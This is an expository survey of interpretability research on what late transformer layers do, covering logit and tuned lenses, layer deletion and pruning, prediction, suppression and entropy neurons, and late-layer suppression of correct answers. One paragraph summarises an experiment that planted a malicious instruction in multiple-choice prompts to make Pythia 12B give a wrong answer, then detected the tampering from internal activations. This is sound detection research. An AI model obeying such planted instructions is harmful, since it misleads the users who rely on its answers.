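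The logit lens and the tuned lens differ most in early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four models and found that early layers mostly predict very common tokens and later layers revise those predictions. After the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of top guesses were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. With the logit lens, most top guesses in the same layers were outside the thousand most frequent tokens.

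Gupta and colleagues think the logit lens is the inaccurate one, and they tested whether the tuned lens is simply biased toward common words. On average, the tuned lens gave these words about the same probability as the final layer did, while the logit lens gave them far too little. They also trained a new lens with errors on "the" weighted at a thousandth of the normal amount, and "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in early layers.

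So the lens isn't inflating common words, but it is less clear that the first layer contains a guess. If a vector held nothing that the translator could use, the translator would minimize KL divergence by ignoring the vector and outputting each token's overall frequency, which the learned bias can do by itself. The top guess would then always be a common word. A top guess of "the" could therefore mean either that the model is guessing "the" or that the lens can't extract anything from the layer.

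### What a falling KL curve shows

Studies of depth often compute D(final output ‖ decoded output) at each layer, average it over many tokens and plot it against relative depth. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) does this for protein models, whose tokens are amino acids, and also counts how many of the top candidates at each layer match those in the final output.

The curve shows how far the decoded distribution is from the final one. In the toy example, the distance is 3.10 bits at the middle layer and zero at the end. With the logit lens, it has to be zero at the end in any model, because the lens and the model perform the same calculation there. The drop is therefore not a finding in itself, but the depth at which it happens might be, if the result holds up with another lens.

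Entropy measures how spread out a layer's prediction is, with lower values meaning a more concentrated prediction. It falls from 1.20 bits to 0.30 in the toy example, though a low-entropy prediction can still favor the wrong word. When entropy is high and KL divergence is low, the final prediction is also uncertain, as it should be after a phrase like "My favorite number is".

Suppose the curve for some model drops steeply until 80% relative depth and is nearly flat afterward. This isn't enough to conclude that output preparation starts at 80%, because the average may combine tokens whose predictions settled at 30% with others that settled at 95%. Late layers may also do substantial computation that barely changes the next-token probabilities, such as computation that helps predict later tokens. In the steep part, the model could be finding the answer or converting an answer it has already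 stored into the coordinates that the unembedding uses.

Predictions can become less accurate as they approach the model's final output. Belrose and colleagues gave models a series of worked examples with wrong labels, followed by a new question. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the tuned lens was most accurate at an intermediate layer, and accuracy had fallen to chance by the final layer. Judged only by distance from the final output, that intermediate layer's prediction would look unfinished, even though it was the most accurate.

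KL divergence also misses most of what changes in the distribution, because it weights each token by its final probability and so barely counts tokens that end up unlikely. In the toy example, the probability of "France" falls from 0.67 to 0.002, but its term in the sum is only about −0.02 bits. Nearly all of the 3.10 bits come from "Paris". If the model had represented France in order to work out its capital, the curve would barely show it.

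A layer may also hold information that doesn't show up in the decoded distribution at all. If the toy stream had a third entry that all three rows of the unembedding ignored, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) would give identical predictions and identical KL divergence, whatever the third entry represented. Real unembeddings seldom ignore a direction completely, but many differences between vectors could have little effect on the leading tokens. Kongmanee (2025), in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, concludes that an answer missing from the logit lens may still be decodable from the layer by other means.

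The original tuned-lens paper contains some evidence of this. The researchers added a malicious instruction to multiple-choice prompts, telling Pythia 12B to print a particular wrong answer, and tried to detect the tampering from the tuned lens's scores for the answer options at every layer. This worked almost perfectly on five of nine tasks. On a sixth, a set of questions about time, the method scored 0.74 at best, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector that used the raw vector from a single middle layer scored 1.00 on the same questions. The vector evidently contained signs of tampering that the scores for the answer options did not.

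Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test in *What do your logits know?*. They showed images of simple objects to three models that accept pictures and text, and asked for one-word answers to questions such as "Is there a blue sphere in the image?" They then trained linear probes to recover details of the image from the residual stream, from the tuned lens's scores for "yes" and "no" at every layer, and from the model's final scores for the same two tokens. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

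| What the probe used | Accuracy on the color of the object asked about (chance: 0.12) | Average error in counting the other objects (baseline: 2.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, best layer | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Tuned-lens scores for two tokens, all layers | 0.62 | 1.13 |
| Final scores for two tokens | 0.14 | 1.78 |

The lens scores kept a fair amount of detail, and adding other spellings of "yes" and "no" raised color accuracy to 0.84. But for two of the four properties of background objects, a linear probe on the two-token scores did no better than chance, while a probe on the residual stream reached 0.67 and 0.65.

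The details were also easiest to recover at different depths in the two kinds of reading, at an intermediate layer in the residual stream but at the very end in the logits decoded with the tuned lens at each layer. Someone using only the lens might conclude that the model was still computing the details of the scene in the last layers, when most of them were available well before.

The information was still present once the answer was ready. Probes on the last layer's residual stream did about as well as probes on the best layer. Fedzechkina and colleagues could therefore recover much of the scene at the only depth where the KL divergence is zero by definition, from a vector that was then used only to produce "yes" or "no". Successful probes don't show that the model was using this information, and a one-word answer would require little of it.

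## Deleting and swapping layers

The lenses read a network without changing it. Another way to learn what a layer does is to remove it, or run it out of order, and see how the predictions change. If late layers only refine a choice that earlier layers have already made, removing a late layer should seldom change the model's top guess.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted layers one at a time by setting each layer's contribution to zero. They also swapped neighboring layers. In a five-layer model, deleting layer 3 gives 1-2-4-5, and swapping layers 3 and 4 gives 1-2-4-3-5.

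A 2025 revision covers 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The main deletion and swap results come from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models. The team ran each altered model on one million tokens of the Pile, a large public collection of text, and compared its output with the original model's. They measured the KL divergence between the two, how often the top prediction stayed the same, and the entropy and loss of the altered model's predictions. Three benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

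Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, which the team measured as the share of top guesses that stayed the same. This range can't include the first layer, because deleting or swapping it ruined every model. The ruined models spread their probability over a great many tokens rather than repeating one token over and over. Lad and colleagues think the first layer is an extension of the embedding that converts token vectors into the coordinates the rest of the network uses. Without it, every later layer receives vectors unlike any it received in training.

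The middle layers were far more robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. That makes sense if neighboring layers mostly make independent additions, since changing the order of terms doesn't change their sum.

The team compared what each layer in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B wrote to the stream before and after a swap. Most components wrote much the same thing in their new position. But in the first half of the network, an MLP that had moved one place earlier wrote something closer to the usual output of the layer it replaced than to its own. This resemblance dropped sharply about halfway through the network. In the second half, MLPs kept producing their usual output, which was nearly at right angles to that of their neighbors. The team uses this change, among other evidence, to propose four stages of processing. It also means that a model can do without a layer even if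 that layer is quite specialized.

### Is the last layer special?

Swapping the last two layers damaged some models' predictions about as much as tampering with the first layer, but the GPT-2 models largely kept theirs. The comparison covered only GPT-2 and Pythia, so the fragile models must be Pythias. The two families differ in several ways that might explain this, though no experiment in the paper tests these differences separately. OpenAI trained GPT-2 with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training. GPT-2 runs attention before the MLP, while Pythia runs both at once. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, twice as many as the similarly sized Pythia 1.4B.

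An appendix to the tuned-lens paper seems to contradict the result for Pythia. Belrose and colleagues replaced each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B with the identity, one at a time, and measured the loss on text from the Pile. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer, including the last, changed the loss almost imperceptibly.

This is probably because swapping layers at the top of the stack is a very different intervention from deleting one. The choice of model can't explain it, because Lad and colleagues also tested Pythia 6.9B. The kind of deletion can't either, because replacing a layer with the identity is the same as setting its contribution to zero. Deleting the last layer leaves every remaining layer with its normal input, and the output is exactly what the logit lens would give one layer below the top. Swapping the last two layers gives both of them unfamiliar input.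 The second-to-last layer now processes a stream that already contains the last layer's contribution, which may be very large, since the vectors that MLPs wrote were longest in the final layers in all 16 models. So the swap may show only that these two layers have to run in order.

The measured effect of a deletion also depends on the metric, since a deletion that barely affects the loss could still change a fair share of top guesses. Suppose a model gives "big" a probability of 0.55 and "large" 0.45, and a deletion reverses the two numbers. If the text uses each word half the time, the average loss is 1.01 bits both before and after the deletion. The KL divergence is just 0.03 bits, but the top guess changes every time.

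Both deletion experiments replace contributions with zero, a weakness they share with the logit lens. If a layer adds the same vector to nearly every input, removing that vector can do a lot of damage even though it contains no information about the text. Replacing the layer's contribution with its average would avoid this. Belrose and colleagues used the average when they ablated single directions, but not when they deleted layers. Lad and colleagues used zero so that their deletions would be comparable with their swaps.

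### Why a model can lose a layer

Residual connections offer one explanation. Take a network with two layers, F1 and F2, and input x. Its output is x + F1(x) + F2(x + F1(x)). If F2 were linear, this would equal

x + F1(x) + F2(x) + F2(F1(x))

which is a sum of four paths: one that skips both layers, two that use a single layer and one that uses both. Every further layer doubles the number of paths, so 32 layers give about 4.3 billion. Deleting a layer removes half of them and leaves the other half intact. Real layers aren't linear, so the paths don't separate this neatly, but the network may still behave somewhat like an ensemble of many shallower ones.

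Veit and colleagues proposed in 2016 that image classifiers learn shallow subnetworks that work in parallel toward the same prediction. As Belrose and colleagues recount, these classifiers survived the loss of a layer only if they had residual connections. Lad and colleagues suspect that language models learn such subnetworks too. They proposed this hypothesis to explain their deletion results, so those results aren't independent evidence for it.

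Later layers might also compensate for the missing one, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose layer 20 normally raises the logit of "Paris" by 2 and layer 24 raises it by 1. In a pure ensemble, deleting layer 20 would lower the logit by 2. With self-repair, layer 24 might add 2.5 instead of 1, so the logit would fall by only 0.5. To test for this, a researcher could delete layer 20 while holding all later layers' contributions at their original values. If this did much more damage than deleting layer 20 and letting the later layers respond, those layers had been compensating. Lad and colleagues mention self-repair as a possible cause but don't run this test.

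Self-repair makes deletion a biased measure of importance. If later layers compensate well for a deleted layer, that layer looks unimportant even if it does essential work in the intact model. The bias should shrink toward the top of the stack, where fewer layers remain to compensate, and disappear at the last layer, which has none after it. Other things being equal, deletion should therefore make late layers look more important than middle ones.

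Some training methods prepare a network for missing parts. Stochastic depth drops whole layers at random during training. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, a milder method that removes single activations, and Lad and colleagues think this may help explain why its results vary more smoothly with depth than Pythia's. But such training can't be necessary for robustness, because Veit's image classifiers tolerated deletions without stochastic depth, and Pythia's middle layers are robust without dropout.

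### Deep layers that do little

The ensembling and self-repair explanations both assume that the deleted layer was useful. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, found that nearly half the layers in Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and other popular families were less effective than expected. They attribute the weakness of many deep layers to Pre-LN, the standard arrangement in which each layer normalizes only its own copy of the stream.

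The residual stream grows with depth, which weakens later additions. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) calculates that if each layer adds an independent vector of length 1, the stream's expected squared length after L layers is L. After 36 layers its length is about 6, so layer 37 would have to add a vector of about that length to overwrite it. Sun and colleagues find that under Pre-LN the output variance can grow exponentially with depth, much faster than in this calculation.

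*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) restates the theorem that very deep layers approach the identity if the variance grows exponentially and the weights and activations are independent Gaussian variables with a mean of zero. Replacing such a layer with the identity would change little. The assumptions are strong, since training makes weights depend on the data, but the paper also reports the predicted pattern in models trained for the study at several depths and a constant width. Individual layers had less effect and were more redundant in the deeper models. Those models also had more parameters, so depth wasn't the only difference.

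Training seems to affect how weak the deep layers are. Sun and colleagues propose dividing the normalized input to layer l by the square root of l, so layer 16 receives its input at a quarter of the usual size. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) studied models that start out shallow and gain layers during training. These models generally used their later layers more than ordinary models did, even when both kinds used Sun and colleagues' rescaling.

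Weak layers can still be useful. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared ways of training very deep models at the same peak learning rate. Ordinary Pre-LN models kept improving with depth up to 256 layers, far more than most language models have, and got worse only at 512. Models with the rescaling got worse beyond 96 layers. The Pre-LN models' steady gains would be hard to explain if their deeper layers did nothing.

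If normalization explains much of the robustness in the second half of a model, that robustness is poor evidence that the model has finished processing the content by then. Deleting those layers may have little effect because their additions are small compared with the residual stream, regardless of what the additions represent.

### Pruning and multiple-choice tests

Deleting layers makes a model cheaper to run. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed increasing shares of the layers from several models and tested what was left on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy stayed roughly flat and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. It fell after they removed 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen models.

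ShortGPT, another pruning method from 2024, removes the layers whose output points in nearly the same direction as their input. This measure has the scale problem, since a late layer can look expendable just because the residual stream already has a large norm. The layer's small addition may still matter a great deal if later layers, or the unembedding, are sensitive to that direction.

In deeper layers, the attention steps are more expendable than the MLPs. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) removed one or the other from deeper layers of Llama-2. Keeping 66% of the attention steps lowered performance by 1.8%, while keeping 66% of the MLPs lowered it by 13.1%. At least on these benchmarks, the deeper layers evidently don't need to collect much more information from earlier positions, but the processing they do at each position still matters.

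In the same paper, cutting whole layers from the 7B model until 66% of the network remained, rather than 90%, lowered its average score from 50.8 to 42.1. But its score on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, rose from 39.6 to 46.2. The paper concludes that pruning can make models more truthful, though a model that had simply forgotten the misconceptions might get the same result.

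*Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) removed layers from Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B to find which were most important. After layer deletions or insertions, the models scored zero on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and on HumanEval, a programming test. The researchers therefore used two multiple-choice tests instead, on which the shallow layers appeared to matter most. This was reasonable for their purposes, but it excluded the tasks that might have shown a need for deeper layers.

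### What pruned models can no longer do

Later work found that the measured effect of removing layers depends on the scoring method. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) scored the same multiple-choice benchmark, MMLU, in different ways, including comparing the probabilities a model gives to the options and letting the model write until it reaches an answer. When LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B had to write their answers, removing middle and deep layers caused large drops in score that didn't appear when the researchers compared probabilities.

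This makes it risky to draw a boundary from any one benchmark. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) skipped and repeated blocks of layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and measured accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Skipping or repeating blocks that included layers from both sides of layer 6 made accuracy collapse. Skipping layers past layer 25 left accuracy roughly unchanged, and repeating layers 18 to 22 raised it. However, deep layers of the same model were important when it had to write out its answers to MMLU, so layer 25 can't be assumed to be where the main computation ends.

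This may be partly because errors accumulate. Suppose a deletion leaves the model's top prediction for the next token unchanged 95% of the time, independently at each token. A 100-token answer would then be unchanged less than 1% of the time. Most changes are harmless, such as "large" for "big", but one wrong digit can spoil a calculation.

Accumulated errors aren't the whole explanation, though. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, 2026). Some deletions caused sharp drops in math and programming performance, while summaries of news articles were mostly unaffected. One pruned model worked through a word problem correctly until it multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364 instead of 192.

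To isolate arithmetic, the team gave the Llama model 200 problems such as "(7 + 5) - 6" and checked only whether the correct digit was its top prediction for the next token. Deleting layers near the middle substantially lowered accuracy here too, even though errors can't build up over a single token. Qwen, by contrast, commonly made arithmetic mistakes after the team deleted deeper layers, so the layers that matter for arithmetic aren't at the same relative depth in every model.

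Other deletions affected the form of the output. Without layer 23, Qwen often failed to match parentheses when writing code. Without layer 24, Mistral still solved problems but kept rambling after giving a valid answer.

After losing a quarter of its layers and being retrained, the Llama model recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks that required it to write. Training on GSM8K problems raised a pruned Llama's score on them from 0.9% to 51.5%, still well below the intact model's 79.3%. A pruned Mistral reached 11.3%, compared with 46.1% for the intact model. Shrestha and colleagues worked with a single GPU and don't claim that full recovery is impossible. They also tested Minitron, a Llama model whose developers removed half its layers and then retrained it on about 94 billion tokens. It still did badly at simple arithmetic, though its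 developers report better results after further stages of training.

A model that can't write an answer may still have the information. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, studied this in models that had lost individual weights rather than layers. They selected questions that Qwen3-8B could answer both freely and from a list of options, then removed half its weights. For 39% of the Swahili questions and 12% of the English ones, the model could no longer write the answer but still picked it from the list. In such cases the first token of the correct answer typically ranked third or fourth. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model had written "Around 1427", and the pruned one wrote "the 15th century". (The researchers counted this as wrong, although it is true.)

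Weight pruning can also damage a model's ability to finish. In *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), pruned reasoning models looped and failed to commit to a final answer, even when they had already reached the correct one. Neither study shows which layers are responsible, since every layer lost some weights. Wen and colleagues' paired test would work just as well on models with missing layers, and could help show whether deleting a late layer removes an answer or only lowers its rank below other candidates.

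### Content, format or confidence

Deleting a layer measures damage to the output, but different kinds of damage can produce the same scores. For example, a model might answer "Rome" instead of "Paris" without one late layer, and "paris" without another. It may have lost a fact in the first case and only the capitalization in the second. If the probabilities changed by the same amounts, the KL divergence, top-1 agreement and entropy would be identical in both cases, because none of these measures depends on what the tokens mean.

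A late layer may also only adjust the model's confidence. Suppose the toy model from the previous section, whose stream ended at (4, 1), has a third entry that the unembedding ignores. The stream reaches the last layer as (4, 1, 10), and that layer only subtracts the 10. A final normalization then scales the stream to a fixed length, say the length of (4, 1, 0). If the last layer is deleted, the third entry takes up most of that length, the other two shrink to 38% of their size, and the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.95 to 0.70. The KL divergence is 0.29 bits, even though the order of the tokens is unchanged and the layer added nothing about Paris.

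Top-1 agreement would identify this case, since the top guess stays the same. Real late layers do seem to affect confidence. When Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice, repeating blocks from the second half of the network consistently lowered the entropy of the final prediction. A pure change of scale could explain this, but so could stronger evidence for one answer.

The kinds of errors Shrestha and colleagues recorded are more informative than any of these averages. Rambling after a valid answer is a problem with the output and is hard to explain as a loss of knowledge. Arithmetic errors are less clear, because a model that fails at "(7 + 5) - 6" may be unable to work out the answer, or may work it out but have trouble producing the digit. Asking how many legs an insect has would help separate the two, because the answer is also 6 but requires no calculation.

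## Neurons that raise or lower the probability of tokens

Deleting a layer removes thousands of neurons at once, so it gives only a rough idea of what the layer does. But each neuron's output vector is fixed, so researchers can predict much of the neuron's effect from its weights, without running the model.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting weights, to find neurons that separate training runs reliably produce. Only about 1% of neurons had a close counterpart in the other copies, meaning a neuron active on the same text. In the later layers, nearly all of the neurons with counterparts raised or lowered the scores of an identifiable group of tokens.

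### Skew and kurtosis

Gurnee and colleagues classify a neuron by comparing its output vector with every row of the unembedding. For GPT-2 this gives 50,257 numbers, each an estimate of how strongly the neuron directly raises or lowers one token's logit. The shape of this distribution determines the neuron's type. They express each number as standard deviations above or below the mean. Skew is the average cube of these values, and its sign shows which side the outliers are on. Kurtosis is the average fourth power, and it is high when a few values lie far from the rest. A normal distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

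Suppose the vocabulary has ten tokens, and a neuron raises the score of "1970" by 3 and doesn't change the other nine. The mean effect is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.9, so "1970" is 3 standard deviations above the mean and every other token is a third of a standard deviation below the mean. The skew is (3³ − 9 × (1/3)³) / 10, or about 2.7, and the kurtosis is (3⁴ + 9 × (1/3)⁴) / 10, or about 8.1. The positive skew makes this a prediction neuron. If the neuron lowers "1970" by 3 instead, the kurtosis is the same but the skew is about −2.7, which makes it a suppression neuron.

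| Effect on ten tokens | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 on one, 0 on nine | 0.81 | 2.7 | 8.1 | Prediction |
| −3 on one, 0 on nine | 0.81 | −2.7 | 8.1 | Suppression |
| +2 on five, −2 on five | 4 | 0 | 1 | Partition |
| +3 on three, 0 on seven | 1.89 | 0.9 | 1.8 | Unclear |

Skew and kurtosis can be much larger with a real vocabulary. A neuron that raised 350 of GPT-2's tokens equally and left the others alone would have a skew of about 12 and a kurtosis of about 142. GPT-2 medium has a neuron much like this that raises the years 1700 to 2050. Another neuron lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis. A third, a partition neuron, raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't. Partition neurons stand out by their high variance.

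The last row of the table shows a weakness of the method: kurtosis falls as a neuron affects more tokens, so the method can miss a neuron that promotes several unrelated groups. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split such neurons into parts. Starting from a neuron's weight vector, they search for a nearby direction with high kurtosis, exclude the tokens that stand out in it, and repeat the search up to 50 times. A search for word-like directions will tend to find some, so the stronger evidence comes from removing them. They removed single directions from the output vectors of randomly chosen neurons in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, then had the model describe each vector in words. Tokens tied to the removed direction became 87–90% less frequent in the descriptions, whereas removing a different direction made them 14–24% more frequent.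 A neuron with low kurtosis may therefore still promote particular words.

### Prediction neurons come before suppression neurons

In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons became more and more common after about the halfway point, until a sudden shift toward suppression neurons at the very end. GPT-2's shared embedding and unembedding matrix might have produced this pattern artificially, but Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same one in five Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

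Lad and colleagues applied the classification to the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families. Prediction neurons appeared near the midpoint, peaked at around 85% relative depth and then declined. Suppression neurons outnumbered them in the last few layers. In the Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons. These densities are 5 to 8 times those in GPT-2 and 3 to 7 times those in Pythia, where only a few percent of neurons fit either type. Phi models also outperform others of their size, but the neurons may have little to do with this because Phi models were trained on different data.

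The number of prediction neurons rises at about the depth where the logit lens's prediction starts to approach the final output quickly. This doesn't show that the neurons produce the prediction, because the two measurements aren't independent. A prediction neuron by definition writes along rows of the unembedding, and the logit lens reads the residual stream with those same rows. Prediction neurons also become scarcer after about 90% relative depth. The KL divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final output keeps falling there, in some models faster than before, so other components must be contributing by then.

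Lad and colleagues suspect that prediction neurons work as an ensemble, with each one slightly raising a token's probability. To test this, they collected passages of 24 tokens, half of them followed by the ending "ing", and trained linear probes to predict "ing" from the activity of 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL. Probes on groups of neurons always did better than probes on single neurons, and probes on groups of prediction neurons beat the model's own average accuracy. This is only weak evidence for an ensemble, because a linear probe rarely gets worse when it has more inputs, and the probe answered a yes-or-no question while the model had to choose among 50,257 tokens.

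More surprisingly, the best single neurons for predicting "ing" were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model. Gurnee and colleagues had similarly noticed that neurons that suppress years were active far more often when the next token was a year. They think these neurons become active when a year is plausible but uncertain, and keep the model from becoming too confident. If so, an active suppression neuron is often a sign that a word is a plausible next token, even though the neuron makes that word less likely.

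### Gated neurons

In GPT-2 and Pythia, a neuron's activation is either positive or close to zero, so its output vector nearly always has the same effect on a token. Most newer models, including Llama, Gemma and OLMo, use gated neurons, which read the stream along two vectors instead of one:

activation = Swish(gate reading) × input reading

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into roughly zero. A gate reading of 4 and an input reading of 2 give an activation of about 8. If the input reading is −2, the activation is about −8, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. The same neuron can therefore raise the probability of "1970" in one passage and lower it in another.

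Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe a neuron in a late layer of OLMo-7B that promotes the token "when" if its activation is strongly negative and suppresses it if the activation is positive. To sort such neurons into prediction and suppression neurons, they guess the usual sign of each neuron's activation from its weights, though they don't put much trust in the guess.

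With a strict cutoff, 1,319 of OLMo's 352,256 neurons counted as prediction neurons and 410 as suppression neurons. The cutoff depends on the decision to label exactly 1,000 neurons as partition neurons, so these counts don't show how common each type is. More than 99% of neurons remained unclassified. The prediction and suppression neurons were mostly in the final layers, as in GPT-2. But because the signs are uncertain, the OLMo results can't really confirm that suppression neurons come later than prediction neurons.

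Gerstner and Schütze also developed a test that compares the direction a neuron reads with the direction it writes, without using the unembedding. Enrichment neurons add more of what they detect, and depletion neurons remove it. In all 12 models they studied, the typical neuron tended toward enrichment in the early and middle layers and toward depletion in the final layers.

This pattern fits the idea that late layers clear away information the model no longer needs, and the evidence for it doesn't depend on comparing neurons with output words. But the pattern may be specific to gated models, since depletion neurons in GPT-2 are mostly in the earlier layers. Gerstner and Schütze also haven't yet removed these neurons to see what they contribute.

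### Neurons that change only confidence

Some neurons have almost no direct effect on any token's logit. Gurnee and colleagues found one in the last layer of GPT-2 medium whose weights were among the largest in the model, although its effects on the logits varied less than those of any other neuron. Training penalizes large weights, so a neuron with weights this large is unlikely to be useless. Gurnee and colleagues called it an entropy neuron because it changed how spread out the predicted probabilities were.

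Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how such neurons operate. Suppose the prediction with logits of 2 for "Paris", 1 for "Rome" and 0 for "London" comes from a residual stream of length 10. An entropy neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 at right angles to the stream, in a direction that the unembedding ignores, which increases the stream's length to 20. The final normalization brings the stream back to its usual length, which halves everything else in it, so the logits become 1, 0.5 and 0. "Paris" is still the most likely token, but its probability drops from 0.67 to 0.51, and the entropy rises from 1.20 bits to 1.47.

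This works only if some directions have almost no effect on the logits. GPT-2 small has about a dozen, which is surprising because its unembedding turns just 768 entries into more than 50,000 logits and could easily use every direction. The entropy neurons write almost entirely in these directions.

To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss twice, once normally and once with the normalization's scaling factor fixed at its original value. Fixing the scale removed a substantial part of the effect for six entropy neurons, and in some cases most of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. Methods that measure only a neuron's direct effect on the logits would have missed this part of the effect. The team found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.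 Further training after pretraining seems to leave these neurons almost unchanged, according to *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025).

The team also gave GPT-2 small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens, to study what the neurons do when text repeats. During the repeat, the model could copy the next token, and its predictions became much more confident. One entropy neuron in the last layer counteracted this rise in confidence. When the researchers kept the neuron's activation from exceeding its average over the first 100 tokens, entropy fell by as much as 70%.

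This neuron acts as a hedge, slightly increasing the loss when the model's top prediction is right and greatly reducing it when a confident prediction is wrong. In one passage, the model assigned a very high probability to "otherapy" as the continuation of "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss.

The neuron's activity depended partly on attention heads halfway through the model that detect repetition, so it responded to information about the text. But it only adjusted the model's confidence in the next token, so it fits the definition of output preparation better than most components do.

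Stolfo and colleagues also discovered token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score according to how common the token is. Without information from the context, a model's best prediction is to give each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, so moving toward those frequencies is another way to hedge. One such neuron in Pythia 410M does this by promoting rare tokens, because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur. Token frequency neurons move some logits more than others, so they can change which token ranks first, whereas entropy neurons scale all the differences between logits by about the same factor and hardly change the order.

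### Late layers can change the answer

Lad and colleagues call the final stage residual sharpening, but they found that the logit lens's entropy sometimes rises in Pythia's last layers. Sharpening alone would lower entropy and leave the top guess unchanged, so the rise suggests that those layers are toning down overconfident predictions.

A suppression neuron can raise or lower the probability of the top guess, depending on which token it suppresses. With the same logits of 2, 1 and 0, lowering "Rome" by 1 raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.67 to 0.79, while lowering "Paris" by 1.5 makes "Rome" the top guess. A neuron in OLMo's last layer suppresses "again", often in places where the text continues with "meanwhile" or "instead", and may have a similar effect.

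Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, had already shown that later layers can replace a right answer with a wrong one. They gave models a series of classified examples, such as sentences marked as positive or negative, and then a new item to classify. In some prompts every example had the wrong label. Up to a certain depth, the logit lens gave similar accuracy with right and wrong labels. After that, accuracy kept rising with right labels but fell with wrong ones. (The tuned-lens experiments with wrong labels were a follow-up to this work.)

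The researchers then zeroed the outputs of parts of GPT-J, a 28-layer model, in every layer after the 16th. The table shows average accuracy over 14 datasets.

| Parts removed after layer 16 | Examples with wrong labels | Examples with right labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| MLPs | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

The later attention heads evidently caused most of the damage. Halawi and colleagues identified five that attended to the labels of similar examples and raised the probability of those labels. Removing these five heads reduced the gap between the two kinds of prompt by 38.9% on average, although the researchers had chosen them using a single toy dataset.

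Removing all the late layers helped the other two models in this comparison much less. Accuracy with wrong labels rose by 2.7 points in GPT-2 XL and 0.9 in GPT-NeoX, and each accuracy score had a standard error of about 1.5 points. "Late" also has a different meaning here, since layer 16 of GPT-J is only just past the middle.

GPT-J may not have been making a mistake. If every example in a prompt labels cheerful sentences as negative, "negative" is a good guess for the next label, and training on next-token prediction rewards good guesses. Either way, the later heads were doing more than sharpening, because they collected information from elsewhere in the prompt and used it to choose an answer.

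*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* makes the stronger claim that models that fail to count the letters in a word compute the right answer and then suppress it in the last two layers. The researchers tested Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 10,000 questions whose answers were 1, 2 or 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and Qwen2.5-3B nearly always answered "1". Yet linear probes at the word's last token recovered the correct count more than 80% of the time in most layers, even when the model answered wrongly. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads shifted about 9% of the probability away from the correct answer, and its MLP shifted another 8%. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the effect came from the last MLP, which shifted 7.5%.

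These percentages probably overstate the suppression. They come from the logit lens and measure the gap between the probabilities of the model's eventual answer and the correct one, using only questions the model got wrong. On those questions, the gap has to be positive at the final layer, whatever happened earlier. If the lens gives all digits a low probability until the last layers, the gap will grow there even if no component lowers the probability of the correct answer.

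The probe results also don't show that the model had computed the answer. The researchers trained a separate probe for each letter, so the probe for "p" didn't need to identify which letter the question was about. At the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, probe accuracy was consistently below 80%.

The researchers got more direct evidence from patching, in which they copied activations from prompts where Qwen2.5-3B favored the right count into altered prompts. Most attention heads moved the model slightly toward the original prompt's answer or had little effect, but one head in the last layer moved it away by 10–15%. Another useful test would be to remove the last MLP and see whether accuracy improves over all the questions, including those the model already gets right.

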